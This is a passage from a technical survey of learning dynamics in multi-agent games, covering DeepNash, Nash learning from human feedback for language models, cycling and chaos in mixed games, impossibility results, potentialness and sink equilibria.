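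*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent trained with the method. Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, so good play requires bluffing and mixed strategies. DeepNash learned entirely by self-play and did not search ahead during games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs.

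These results show that the method can work at scale, but they don't establish that DeepNash reached an equilibrium. The researchers would have had to train the strongest possible opponent against it to measure how far it was from one, and they considered this infeasible for Stratego. DeepNash also approximated the exact dynamics with a neural network. The network gave every move some probability, so DeepNash needed extra steps to remove occasional blunders.

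### Tuning language models as a game

Some researchers now use these methods to tune language models to human preferences. The standard approach gives each response a score and assumes that people usually prefer the response with the higher score. Such scores cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C; another third rank them B, C, A; and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though each annotator is consistent.

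In 2023 Rémi Munos and others proposed Nash learning from human feedback. In this game, two models answer the same prompt, and the model whose answer people prefer wins. At equilibrium, people prefer the model's answers to any other model's at least half the time. Because the game is symmetric, developers can train one model against itself.

Most versions add a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. Averaged over responses, this is the same penalty Perolat and colleagues use. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, combine this penalty with an extragradient step. They prove that, with exact feedback, a bound on the distance from the penalised game's equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at each step.

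The guarantee is weak at realistic scales. It requires η to be less than about 1/(2n), where n is the number of possible responses. With only 100 responses and β = 0.01, halving the bound takes about 14,000 steps, and a language model can produce vastly more than 100 responses. Noisy feedback also leaves an error of up to 4σ² log(3n)/β, where σ measures the noise. If each response's win rate is estimated from 25 comparisons, σ is about 0.1 and this limit is about 23. A model that starts with equal probabilities on all 100 responses is at most 4.6 from equilibrium by the same measure, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

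EGPO did better in practice. Zhou and colleagues used it to tune a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with another model as the judge in place of humans. The judge preferred the best EGPO version to the reference model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Munos's original algorithm, Nash-MD, and 72% for a rival method, MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO only 51–53% of the time.

MPO also beat Nash-MD 51–54% of the time, although it did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive. Giving each model a single score could not reproduce these results, but they don't form a cycle because both methods beat the reference. The differences are small enough that chance may explain them.

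Chen and colleagues drop the penalty, which removes the bias, and use optimistic multiplicative weights. If some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, the last iterate converges at a linear rate after an initial phase. The guaranteed rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest such probability, and with 100 responses that cube is at most one in a million. The condition is doubtful for language models, because the equilibrium would have to include gibberish that loses to almost everything. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Cai and others that the last iterate of such methods can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two actions per player.

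Keeping the penalty but making it very weak also has a drawback. A model learns only from the responses it produces, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard method may explore too little. Its inefficiency can grow exponentially with 1/β. If it were proportional to exp(1/β), for instance, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 would multiply it by about 22,000. The paper's algorithm avoids this growth by seeking out informative responses.

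*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the preference game to image generators. Jumping straight to the best reply against the current model can be unstable, so the method adds a second penalty on updates that move far from the current model. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions the use of a simultaneous game and argues that refinement is more naturally a leader-follower process, in which the model starts from an existing answer and proposes one that people would like better.

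### Letting the players circle and averaging

Developers can also leave the cycling alone and use the average strategy. This works in two-player zero-sum games because the players' regrets add up in a convenient way. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over a time T, and let u be the row player's payoff. The row player's regret is T · max u(p, ȳ) minus what it actually earned, where p ranges over its fixed strategies. The column player's regret is what the row player earned minus T · min u(x̄, q), where q ranges over the column player's fixed strategies. When we add the two, the actual earnings cancel:

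max u(p, ȳ) − min u(x̄, q) = (total regret of both players) / T

The left side is the total the two players could gain by deviating from the averages. In Matching Pennies under continuous-time exponential weights, each player's regret is at most 0.69, so after 100 units of time the averages are within 0.014 points of equilibrium by this measure. In games that aren't zero-sum, the players' earnings generally don't cancel, so the argument fails.

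Neural networks are hard to average directly. One solution is to train another network to imitate the record of past play. Neural Fictitious Self-Play does this, but Perolat and colleagues point out that it kept two datasets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

### Noise, holdouts and other games

Noise can undo much of the benefit of looking ahead. In the game with losses xy and −xy, suppose every gradient has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. An extragradient step reduces the squared distance from equilibrium by a fraction of about η², but the errors add about 2η². These effects balance at a squared distance of about 2, whatever the step size. The table gives the learners' typical (root-mean-square) final distance from equilibrium.

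| Rule | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain gradient** | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| **Extragradient** | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| **Extragradient with a trial step fixed at 0.5** | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| **Plain gradient with a penalty (β/2)x² or (β/2)y², β = 0.2** | 0.82 | 0.23 |

Smaller steps hardly help ordinary extragradient learning because they weaken the inward pull as much as the noise. They do help if the trial step stays long while the real step shrinks, or if the players use a penalty, whose pull is proportional to the step size η. Legacci and colleagues do not establish what happens in harmonic games when players see only the payoff of the action they took. Sellers are normally in this situation because they learn their profit only at the price they charged.

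The convergence theorems for looking ahead also assume that everyone does it. Suppose the player who controls x correctly anticipates the other's next move, while the other takes plain steps:

x_new = x − η(y + ηx), y_new = y + ηx

For small η, this stops the players from spiralling outwards, but they move around a fixed ellipse forever instead of converging. A penalty is more robust, because both players still converge to zero when only one of them has it, as long as β is larger than η.

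A developer who trains both networks of a GAN can impose any training rule on them. Rival firms can't impose a rule on each other, and they may have no reason to cooperate. A player using SGA needs derivatives of the other players' losses, and the correction may raise its own loss. Letcher and colleagues accept this because they want stable training and regard the players as "but a means to an end".

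The global guarantees apply only to restricted classes of games, mainly harmonic and two-player zero-sum games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues leave open whether their techniques can be extended to general games by splitting each game into potential and harmonic parts.

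## What happens when incentives are partly shared and partly opposed?

When opposed incentives make agents' strategies cycle, adding some shared incentives can leave the cycle intact, end it abruptly, or make the strategies keep changing without settling or returning to where they started. A mixed game therefore doesn't behave like an average of a cooperative game and a competitive one. No learning rule of the usual kind reaches equilibrium in every mixed game, and in large ones play often stays volatile.

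### An abrupt switch

The γ family consists of γ parts coordination and 1 − γ parts Matching Pennies. Let x and y be the probabilities that the row and column players show heads. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = (2 − γ) · x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = (3γ − 2) · y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The row player always drifts towards the side that the column player favours. The column player does the same if γ is above 2/3, and drifts the other way if γ is below it. As in Matching Pennies, one quantity stays constant:

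[x(1 − x)]^(2 − 3γ) · [y(1 − y)]^(2 − γ)

Below 2/3, both exponents are positive. The quantity peaks at 50–50 and its contours are closed loops around that point, so the players circle it forever. Above 2/3, the first exponent is negative, 50–50 becomes a saddle, and the contours run into the corners. Every starting point that isn't already pure then leads to heads–heads or tails–tails, except those on a single curve that leads to the saddle.

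| γ | Long-run play | Time for a small loop | Row's average payoff | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed loops | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | closed loops | 14.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | closed loops | 48 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | strict equilibrium | – | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | strict equilibrium | – | 1 | 1 |

While the players circle, their coins match half the time, and each earns γ/2 on average. Once they settle, the coins always match, so the row player earns 1 and the column player earns 2γ − 1. As γ passes 2/3, the row player's payoff therefore jumps from 1/3 to 1, while the column player's rises from 1/3 without a jump.

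Almost the only advance sign of this in the players' behaviour is that the loops get slower. In ten units of time, a run at γ = 0.65 completes only a fifth of a small loop, and an observer could easily mistake the slow drift for convergence.

The mixture also affects which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose the row player starts at 20% heads and the column player at 65%. At γ = 1 they end at tails–tails. At γ = 0.7 they end at heads–heads, because the column player learns so slowly that the row player starts to favor heads before the column player starts to favor tails.

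In every two-player game with two actions each, play either circles or settles from almost every start, unless some payoffs are exactly equal. If the four gains around the square all point clockwise or all point counterclockwise, suitable weights make the game harmonic and play circles. Otherwise the game has a strict equilibrium and play settles. If we draw the payoffs at random, 2 of the 16 equally likely patterns of gains produce circling, which is one game in eight.

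### Neither settling nor returning

Larger games allow behaviour that neither the shared nor the opposed incentives would produce alone. But Legacci and colleagues recount that, under the replicator equation, a point can attract all nearby paths only if it is a strict equilibrium. The equation preserves volume in the space of the players' scores, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink onto a mixed equilibrium.

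Shapley's rock-paper-scissors is the sum of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which makes the players circle, and a shared interest in avoiding ties, which on its own would make them settle on actions that never tie. Near the even mixture, the two effects add up. The players go around once every 22 units of time, and the difference between their strategies grows about 38-fold on each loop. The shared interest causes this growth, which destroys the recurrence seen in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The game's only equilibrium is the even mixture, which is not strict, so from almost every start the players never settle.

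Two players who start with exactly the same strategy are an exception. They stay identical and converge to the even mixture, but even the smallest difference between them would grow.

Legacci and colleagues simulated a similar blend for three players with two actions each, weighting a potential game by γ and a harmonic game by 1 − γ. Play was periodic at γ = 0, stopped being recurrent as γ increased, and converged to a pure equilibrium at γ = 1. They leave the theory of such blends open, but their payoff tables allow some calculations.

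At γ = 0, the game has a whole curve of mixed equilibria, where all three players randomise and none can gain by changing strategy. At γ = 0.2, only two remain. A harmonic game of this size would have infinitely many, because its paths stay on nested spheres and a smooth flow on a sphere must have a stationary point. So no choice of weights can make the game harmonic at γ = 0.2, and the recurrence theorem no longer applies. Near one of the two equilibria, paths spiral outwards, and each loop is about 7% wider than the last.

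There is still no strict equilibrium at that stage. One appears when γ exceeds 11/23 (about 0.48), and a second appears when γ exceeds 23/28 (about 0.82). Even then, only paths that start near a strict equilibrium are guaranteed to converge to it.

### Why no rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled learning rule can find the equilibrium in all these games. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They do not assume that players try to earn more, so the result covers far more rules than the replicator equation.

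One example is a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players are arranged in a circle, and each chooses one of two actions, earning 1 if the next player chooses the other action. The next player's payoff doesn't depend on theirs in return, so the game is an exact half-and-half mixture of shared and opposed incentives, with a potentialness of ½. In its only equilibrium, every player randomises evenly between the two actions.

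The proof uses the fact that each player's equilibrium strategy depends on somebody else's payoffs:

1. Player 1 must randomise in whatever way makes player 3 indifferent. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability moves from 50% to, say, 51%, while the other two stay at 50%.
2. A rule that works in both games must leave player 1 at rest at 50% in the original game and at 51% in the altered one.
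3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule cannot distinguish them. Player 1 must therefore stand still at every probability near 50% whenever the others are at 50%.
4. A player's distance from equilibrium then has no direct effect on that player's own speed. The same holds for all three players, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero.
5. The rates at which nearby paths grow or shrink must then add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative.

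Under the replicator equation, for instance, play in Jordan's game approaches the equilibrium in one direction (rate −½) and spirals away from it in the other two (rate ¼ each).

The theorem assumes continuous time, a smooth rule with no memory beyond the current strategies, and exponentially fast convergence near the equilibrium. It holds even for families containing only games arbitrarily close to Jordan's, so excluding a few unusual games doesn't avoid the result. But it doesn't apply to families in which players can infer the others' payoffs from their own. Uncoupled rules do converge in two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games.

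Players can also reach equilibrium through memory and random experimentation. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who recall the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium if one exists. Each player repeats their action if the last two rounds were identical and they are content with the result, and otherwise chooses at random. This is closer to blind search than to learning. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, finding the equilibrium would take on the order of a million rounds.

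The impossibility theorem in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* drops the requirement that rules be uncoupled. Players may know everything about the game, as long as their joint strategies move continuously, without randomness or memory. The proof uses a three-by-three game whose equilibria form a closed six-sided loop. Suppose that under some rule every path converged to the loop, and that even arbitrarily small errors could never carry play around a cycle elsewhere. The rule would then shrink the whole strategy space onto a thin ring around the loop. But the strategy space has no hole, and continuous motion cannot create the one in the ring, so no rule can meet both conditions in this game.

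That game is a special case, but a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria covers a set of games with positive volume. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it applies even if players may earn up to about 0.09 less than their best reply would give them. The theorem only rules out methods for which the places where play can stay or recur are exactly the approximate equilibria, so it doesn't rule out a method that computes one exact equilibrium and moves play directly to it.

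Biggar and colleagues prove that a single step of that method is as hard to compute as the equilibrium. Players can quickly find any equilibrium that lies on a given line, so if they could quickly compute the direction towards their target, they could quickly find the target too. A second family of convergent rules, which divides the strategy space into regions around the different equilibria, is also intractable under a standard assumption.

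Their most general result concerns measures of progress. Suppose a quickly computable rule converged in every game, and a quickly computable number fell with every step, as the loss does when a single model trains. Finding equilibria would then be no harder than a class of problems that includes finding a local minimum by gradient descent. Most complexity theorists doubt that it is that easy, so developers should not expect to find a universal loss function for multi-agent training, although particular games may have one. No one yet knows whether such a rule could exist without a measure of progress, and Biggar and colleagues show that the usual style of proof probably can't settle the question.

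### Chaos in games of pure conflict

Play that never converges can still be easy to predict if it follows a closed loop. Chaotic play is harder to predict, and it can occur even in rock-paper-scissors. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer simulated two replicator learners in versions of the game where ties can also carry a payoff. They found chaos in zero-sum versions. According to *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, the path could be simple or complex depending on where the players started.

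These games are harmonic, so play is also recurrent: it keeps returning close to earlier states. Predicting when it will return requires knowing the starting point extremely precisely. This kind of chaos does not lower the players' average payoffs. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts it with chaos in congestion games, where drivers do worse than at equilibrium even on average.

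*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) studies two-player zero-sum games in which players learn in separate rounds, using multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate η. It proves that the volume of a small cloud of starting points in the space of cumulative payoffs grows exponentially. A tiny difference between starting points doubles in a time at most proportional to 1/η². The result also holds for networks of many players, and for players who use different rules from one part of the FTRL family or slowly lower their learning rates.

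"Chaos" has a weaker meaning here than usual, because cumulative payoffs can grow without limit. The theorem establishes sensitivity to the starting point, but this alone does not show that the motion is irregular. In the game with losses xy and −xy, for example, nearby trajectories of gradient learners also separate exponentially, yet each follows a regular outward spiral. Some differences in cumulative payoffs also barely affect play for a time. A player whose log-odds favour heads by 10 and one whose log-odds favour it by 20 both play heads more than 99.99% of the time, but the second takes about twice as long to switch to tails.

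The same kind of calculation shows that a remedy for conflict can backfire when interests are shared. Cheung and Piliouras (2020) report in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* that optimistic multiplicative weights shrinks these volumes in zero-sum games but expands them in coordination games, while the plain version does the reverse. In the γ family, the plain version multiplies volumes near 50–50 by 1 + η²(2 − γ)(2 − 3γ)/4 each round, so it switches from expanding to shrinking them as γ rises past 2/3.

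Low regret under a stricter measure would not rule out chaos either. Swap regret measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they used it, so it detects dominated play that ordinary regret misses. Piliouras and colleagues prove that learning can be chaotic in very small games even when swap regret per round falls as fast as 1/T.

### Competition and memory in large games

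Physicists who study large games with random payoffs try to predict the outcome from a few summary numbers. In the games Galla and Farmer studied, chaotic motion could have so many dimensions that it was effectively random. Sanders and colleagues concluded that chaos "may be the norm" in complicated games.

*Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) considers many players with only two actions each. Every player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others, but must use the same action in all of them. The game is named after a model of disordered magnets. Two parameters matter most.

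The competition parameter Γ is the correlation between what two players gain from matching each other. At Γ = 1 every pair agrees on whether to match, and the whole game is a potential game. At Γ = −1 every pair plays a form of Matching Pennies. Values in between give mixtures, with a potentialness of about

√(1 + Γ) / (√(1 + Γ) + √(1 − Γ))

The other parameter is memory loss. In each round, a player's scores shrink by a fraction α before the new payoffs are added, so memory lasts about 1/α rounds. The quantity that matters is λ = α/β, where β measures how strongly the scores influence play. Forgetting pulls players back towards an even mixture of actions, like the penalty that Perolat and colleagues use to stop cycling.

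Suppose no player has a built-in preference for either action. Near the even mixture, the payoffs push players away at a rate of up to (1 + Γ)σ, where σ is the typical size of a player's total stakes, and forgetting pulls them back at a rate of 2λ. Play therefore settles at the even mixture if λ exceeds

λ_crit = (1 + Γ)σ/2

| Γ | Potentialness | λ_crit when σ = 1 | Typical outcome if λ is well below λ_crit |
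|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.25 | never settles |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 | settles at one of many points |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | settles at one of many points |

In games of pure conflict, even the slightest forgetting makes play settle. Play stays volatile mainly in games that mix conflict with common interest, when the conflict outweighs the common interest and players have long memories. In Chan and Galla's example with 100 players and Γ = −0.5, all the players converge to the even mixture at λ = 0.3, but play remains volatile at λ = 0.1. With their β of about 0.1, the boundary between settling and volatility corresponds to a memory of about 40 rounds.

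Simulations of 20 random games for each setting, with 100 players and 40 starting points per game, largely matched the theory's predicted boundary. Each run lasted up to 50,000 steps. The runs were checked for convergence but not for chaos, so some of the volatile ones may have been slow, regular cycles or long transients.

Forgetting also makes players respond less to their payoffs. At a resting point, a player's log-odds of choosing the better action equal that action's payoff advantage divided by λ. With λ = 0.5 and an advantage of 0.5, the player picks the worse action 27% of the time. So agents can settle because they are ignoring useful information. Forgetting can also work outside conflict. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds that memory loss can prevent chaos in congestion games.

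### Is chaos typical?

The claim that chaos is the norm holds only for certain learners in certain random games. Whether play settles depends partly on the game's size, and seven in eight random two-by-two games do settle. It also depends on the learning rule, not just the payoffs. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that if there are enough players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. About 63% of large games with independently drawn payoffs have a pure equilibrium. The theorem sets no limit on how long play takes to reach it.

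The more serious objection is that people design most of the games that AI systems play. Independent random draws would almost never produce a zero-sum game or a team with one shared reward. Even a little structure can matter a lot. When Chan and Galla gave players random built-in preferences for one action, the stable region grew, because players with a strong preference respond less to everyone else.

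However, design doesn't guarantee stability. Rock-paper-scissors is highly structured, and learning in it can still be chaotic. The random-game results are most useful as a default expectation for large groups of competing agents with long memories when nothing else is known about their payoffs.

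## Can one tell from the payoffs whether training will settle?

The payoffs sometimes show whether training will settle. If a game has no pure equilibrium, plain FTRL almost never converges, and anyone with the payoff table can check for one cell by cell. If a pure equilibrium exists, it is harder to tell whether learners will reach it. Researchers have tried two predictors based on how much each player would gain by switching actions. Potentialness condenses all these gains into one number, while the preference graph keeps only the direction of each gain. Both predict the outcome correctly in many games, but each fails on some very small ones.

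### A million random games

Bichler and colleagues tested potentialness on random games with up to ten players or 24 actions. For each size they generated a million games, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They sorted the games into 20 bands by potentialness and let learners play them.

The learners used multiplicative weights, knew the expected payoff of each of their actions, and started from an even mixture. The learning rate in round t was 8/t^(1/20), which falls only from 8 to about 5.5 over the 2,000 rounds of a run. A run counted as converged if every player came within one part in 100 million of the payoff from a best reply. This test is strict but fair, because learners near an equilibrium where any deviation lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 would pass it within a few hundred rounds.

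Training rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. The pattern was the same with 25 random starting points per game and with smaller learning rates.

The convergence rates cover only games that have a strict equilibrium. About 37% of large random games have none, and learning would fail to converge in those. Convergence also varied a lot between games of similar potentialness, so potentialness predicts the average over many games better than the outcome of a single game.

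Both the average potentialness and its spread fell as the games grew. The fall in the average follows from how many numbers it takes to specify each part of a game. When all payoffs are independent draws, the squared size of each part is, on average, proportional to that count. With two players and 24 actions each, the potential part takes 575 numbers and the harmonic part takes 529, so typical potentialness is √575/(√575 + √529), or 0.51. With ten players and two actions each, the counts are 1,023 and 4,097, and typical potentialness is 0.33. Large random games of the same size all have nearly the same potentialness, so it is of little use for telling them apart.

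### Familiar games

Bichler and colleagues also computed the potentialness of some textbook games:

| Game | Potentialness | Did learning reach a pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching Pennies** | 0.00 | no |
| **Jordan's two-player games** | 0.00 to 0.50 | no |
| **Shapley's game** | 0.36 | no |
| **Battle of the Sexes** | 0.94 | yes |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 | yes |

The score of 0.94 for the Battle of the Sexes is puzzling. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In the usual version, they get 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go separately. The gains around the square are then −2, +2, −1 and +1, which sum to zero, so the game is an exact potential game and should score 1. Bichler and colleagues took their payoffs from a 2007 textbook and do not print them. Multiplying one person's payoffs in the usual version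 by 1.14 would lower the score to 0.94 without changing what either person wants.

The range of potentialness for Jordan's games shows the same weakness. These games are two-player relatives of Matching Pennies, separate from the three-player game in the same 1993 paper by Jordan. Each game's only equilibrium is mixed, so the players circle in all of them under continuous-time exponential weights, whether the potentialness is 0 or nearly 0.5.

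### Auctions and contests

Auctions are a better test, because money gives the payoffs a common unit. Bichler and colleagues allowed a limited number of evenly spaced bids and found that potentialness levels off as the spacing shrinks. The figures below are for two bidders who both value the prize at 1 and can bid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

| Auction | Who pays | Potentialness | Does learning converge? |
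|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | the winner pays the other bid | 0.54 | yes |
| **First-price** | the winner pays their own bid | 0.42 | yes |
| **All-pay** | both pay their own bids | 0.10 | no |

In the all-pay auction, the bidders outbid each other in small steps until one of them bids 0.9. The other, who has bid 0.8 and would lose all of it, can do no better than drop to zero. The leader then cuts the winning bid to 0.1, and the bidding starts again. This auction has no pure equilibrium. In the first-price auction, the loser pays nothing, so nobody gains by dropping out. If both bid 0.9, each earns 0.05 on average and would earn nothing with any other bid, so this is a strict equilibrium.

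The all-pay auction scores so low because it has almost no potential part. Against a rival who bids at random, raising a bid by 0.1 raises the chance of winning by about 0.1 but also costs 0.1, so the incentives to bid higher and lower nearly cancel.

Bichler and colleagues found that first- and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts. Switching from the first-price to the second-price rule adds the highest bid minus the highest rival bid to each bidder's payoff. Bidders can't influence their rivals' bids, so the switch is equivalent to adding a potential game whose potential is the highest bid. Bichler and colleagues take the identical harmonic parts as support for the idea that the difficulty lies in how an auction awards the prize. But the payment rule matters too, because the all-pay auction awards the prize in the same way and its harmonic part is 1.8 times as large in the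 example above.

Potentialness is higher in a Tullock contest, where a bidder's chance of winning equals their share of the total bids. If the prize is worth 1 and two bidders each bid 0.25, each earns 0.25 on average. A bidder who raises this to 0.35 wins 58% of the time but earns 0.23 on average. Bidding slightly more raises the chance of winning slightly instead of guaranteeing the prize, so the bidders have no reason to keep outbidding each other.

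In another experiment, Bichler and colleagues mixed the potential and harmonic parts of each auction or contest in varying proportions. Every game had a threshold of potentialness above which learning converged, and a pure equilibrium appeared at that same threshold. The threshold differed from game to game, so the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 from random games do not apply to these games.

Private information can make the all-pay auction learnable. Suppose each bidder values the prize at either ½ or 1, with equal probability, and knows only their own value. The possible bids are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Bidding 0 with the low value and 0.3 with the high one is then a strict equilibrium. Neither bidder randomises, but each is uncertain what the other will bid, which removes the incentive to outbid by a small step.

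Potentialness rises steadily as the number of possible values grows from one to four, but a higher score does not guarantee that the all-pay auction has a pure equilibrium. The auction has one with two or four equally spaced values but none with three, where the best replies cycle through four bidding strategies.

### High potentialness without settling

Shapley's game, in which a win pays 1 and a tie pays nothing, shows how far the score can mislead. Let c be the loser's payoff, which is 0 in the usual version. Bichler and colleagues print the two parts for c = 0, and the same method gives the ratio of the potential part to the harmonic part for any c:

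(1 + c) / (√3 (1 − c))

The potentialness is 0.37 at c = 0 (0.36 in the table above, apparently truncated rather than rounded), 0.63 at c = 0.5, and 0.92 at c = 0.9. Learning keeps cycling whenever c is below 1, although the random games suggest it should settle at c = 0.5 and c = 0.9. It cycles because the loser of any round would gain by switching to the action that beats the winner's, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

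Bichler and colleagues describe their experiments as a first positive answer to the open question of whether FTRL still converges after a small change to a potential game. This example shows that it does not always converge. At c = 1 the game is an exact potential game, and an arbitrarily small reduction in c starts the cycle. High potentialness still limits the gain from switching here. At c = 0.9, no player on the cycle can gain more than 0.1 by switching, so play stays close to equilibrium in payoffs while the actions keep changing.

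Calculating potentialness also takes a lot of computing. The method uses a matrix with a row and a column for every possible switch. With five actions per player, the matrix has 10,000 entries for two players, 25 million for four and about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten. A cleverer calculation could avoid the matrix, but it would still need the payoff table, which covers almost 10 million action profiles for ten players.

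### Keeping only the arrows

The preference graph is the deviation flow without the numbers. For each switch between two profiles, an arrow points to the one the switching player prefers, or both ways if the player is indifferent. Rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change the arrows. In the γ family, the column player's arrows reverse at γ = 2/3, the same value at which learning changes from circling to settling.

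A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one member. Unlike pure equilibria, sink equilibria exist in every game, and a computer can find them in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table.

In Shapley's game, suppose the row player shows rock and the column player shows paper. The row player switches to scissors, then the column player to rock, the row player to paper, the column player to scissors, the row player to rock, and the column player back to paper. These six profiles form a closed loop. For every c between 0 and 1, the loser gets more than a tie pays, so arrows lead from all three ties into the loop and none lead back. The loop is therefore the game's only sink equilibrium.

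*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) proved that whenever a sink equilibrium is a single cycle, it attracts all nearby paths of the replicator equation, whatever the sizes of the gains. One can therefore predict where those paths lead without knowing the sizes. Shapley's game, published in 1964, upset the common belief that learning justifies Nash equilibrium.

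The theorem also covers Jordan's three-player game, in which each player wants to differ from the next one in a ring. If all three choose the same action, everyone wants to switch. At each of the other six profiles, exactly one player wants to switch, and these switches form a cycle. Earlier proofs that this cycle is an attractor worked only for special payoffs. Two of the three players earn 1 at every profile on the cycle, so they average 2/3 each, more than the 1/2 they would get by settling at the equilibrium.

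For cycles that some arrows do leave, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test that computers can run quickly. It uses the fact that near a cycle, play stays close to one profile for a while and then moves to the next, and that the lengths of these stays follow a linear rule. In Shapley's game with c = 0.5, for example, that rule is

T(n + 3) = T(n) + T(n + 1) + 2T(n + 2)

where T(n) is the length of the n-th stay. Each stay therefore ends up about 2.5 times as long as the one before. At c = 0.9 the factor is about 11, and a training run of ordinary length could end during a single stay and look as if it had converged.

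### What the arrows settle

In 2019 Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested that sink equilibria might be used to predict where the replicator equation leads in any game. Biggar and Shames proved part of this in 2023, when they showed that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium. An attractor is a set that draws in all nearby paths and contains no smaller set that does. Their result implies that a game can have only finitely many attractors, which nobody had known before. A zero-sum game has just one sink equilibrium, which fully determines the attractor. According to the survey *Preference graphs* (2025), when sink equilibria and Nash equilibria differ, sink equilibria appear to predict long-run play better.

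Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, extended the approach from the replicator equation to a broad class of continuous-time FTRL rules. If a region of strategies is stable, no player can strictly gain by switching from a pure profile inside it to one outside. The converse holds when the region consists of all strategies that use only a given subset of each player's actions. If every switch to an action outside the subset lowers that player's payoff, players who start close to the region converge to it. A strict equilibrium is the case where each player's subset contains one action.

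If every profile can be reached from every other by following the arrows, as in Matching Pennies, the whole game is one sink equilibrium and no smaller region attracts play. One then cannot tell from the graph whether play will be periodic or chaotic. Abbadi and colleagues simulated four such games that had identical arrows and differed in only one payoff, and the games' long-run behaviour differed markedly.

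The two predictors give opposite predictions for random games with many players and few actions. These games have low potentialness, which suggests that learning will fail. But in nearly all of the games that have a pure equilibrium, players who switch one at a time can reach such an equilibrium from any profile. Abbadi and colleagues deduce that strict equilibria are then the only minimal attractors, and suggest that this is why FTRL seems to work well in such games. Their deduction is consistent with the low convergence rates that Bichler and colleagues measured, because it doesn't establish how many starting points lead to a strict equilibrium or how long it takes to get there.

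### Where the arrows mislead

Arrows describe players who switch one at a time, whereas learners all adjust at once. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) uses this difference to refute the conjecture that sink equilibria and attractors correspond one to one. Suppose two players both want to leave a certain profile in a sink equilibrium. If either leaves alone, they stay within the sink equilibrium. If both shift some probability at the same time, they also put some probability on the profile where both have switched, which may lie outside the sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou call such a starting profile a local source. They combined several local sources to build a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

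Abbadi and colleagues found a failure in a smaller game, with three players and two actions each. The first player chooses Front or Back, the second Left or Right, and the third Top or Bottom. When the third player chooses Top, the first two play a form of Matching Pennies. The third player gets 10 for choosing Bottom if the others choose Front and Left, 1 for choosing Top if the first player chooses Back, and 0 otherwise.

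At Back–Left–Bottom all three players want to switch, and no arrow leads there, so the other seven profiles form a closed set. Yet the probability of Back–Left–Bottom can rise from near zero, contrary to what one would expect from the arrows. Suppose the first two players mix evenly and the third almost always chooses Top. The third player would earn 10/4 = 2.5 on average from Bottom and only 0.5 from Top. It therefore moves to Bottom while the other two are still mixing, which raises the probability of Back–Left–Bottom. Abbadi and colleagues prove that this happens under every FTRL rule they consider.

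If the 10 were a 1, all the arrows would stay the same, but Bottom's average payoff would be only 0.25 and the third player would go back to Top. So the outcome of this game depends on the size of a gain, which the graph doesn't show.

### Putting some numbers back

Abbadi and colleagues propose a test that uses the sizes of the gains. For a profile b inside a closed set and a profile a outside it, they compute

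Φ(b, a) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(aᵢ, b₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b)]
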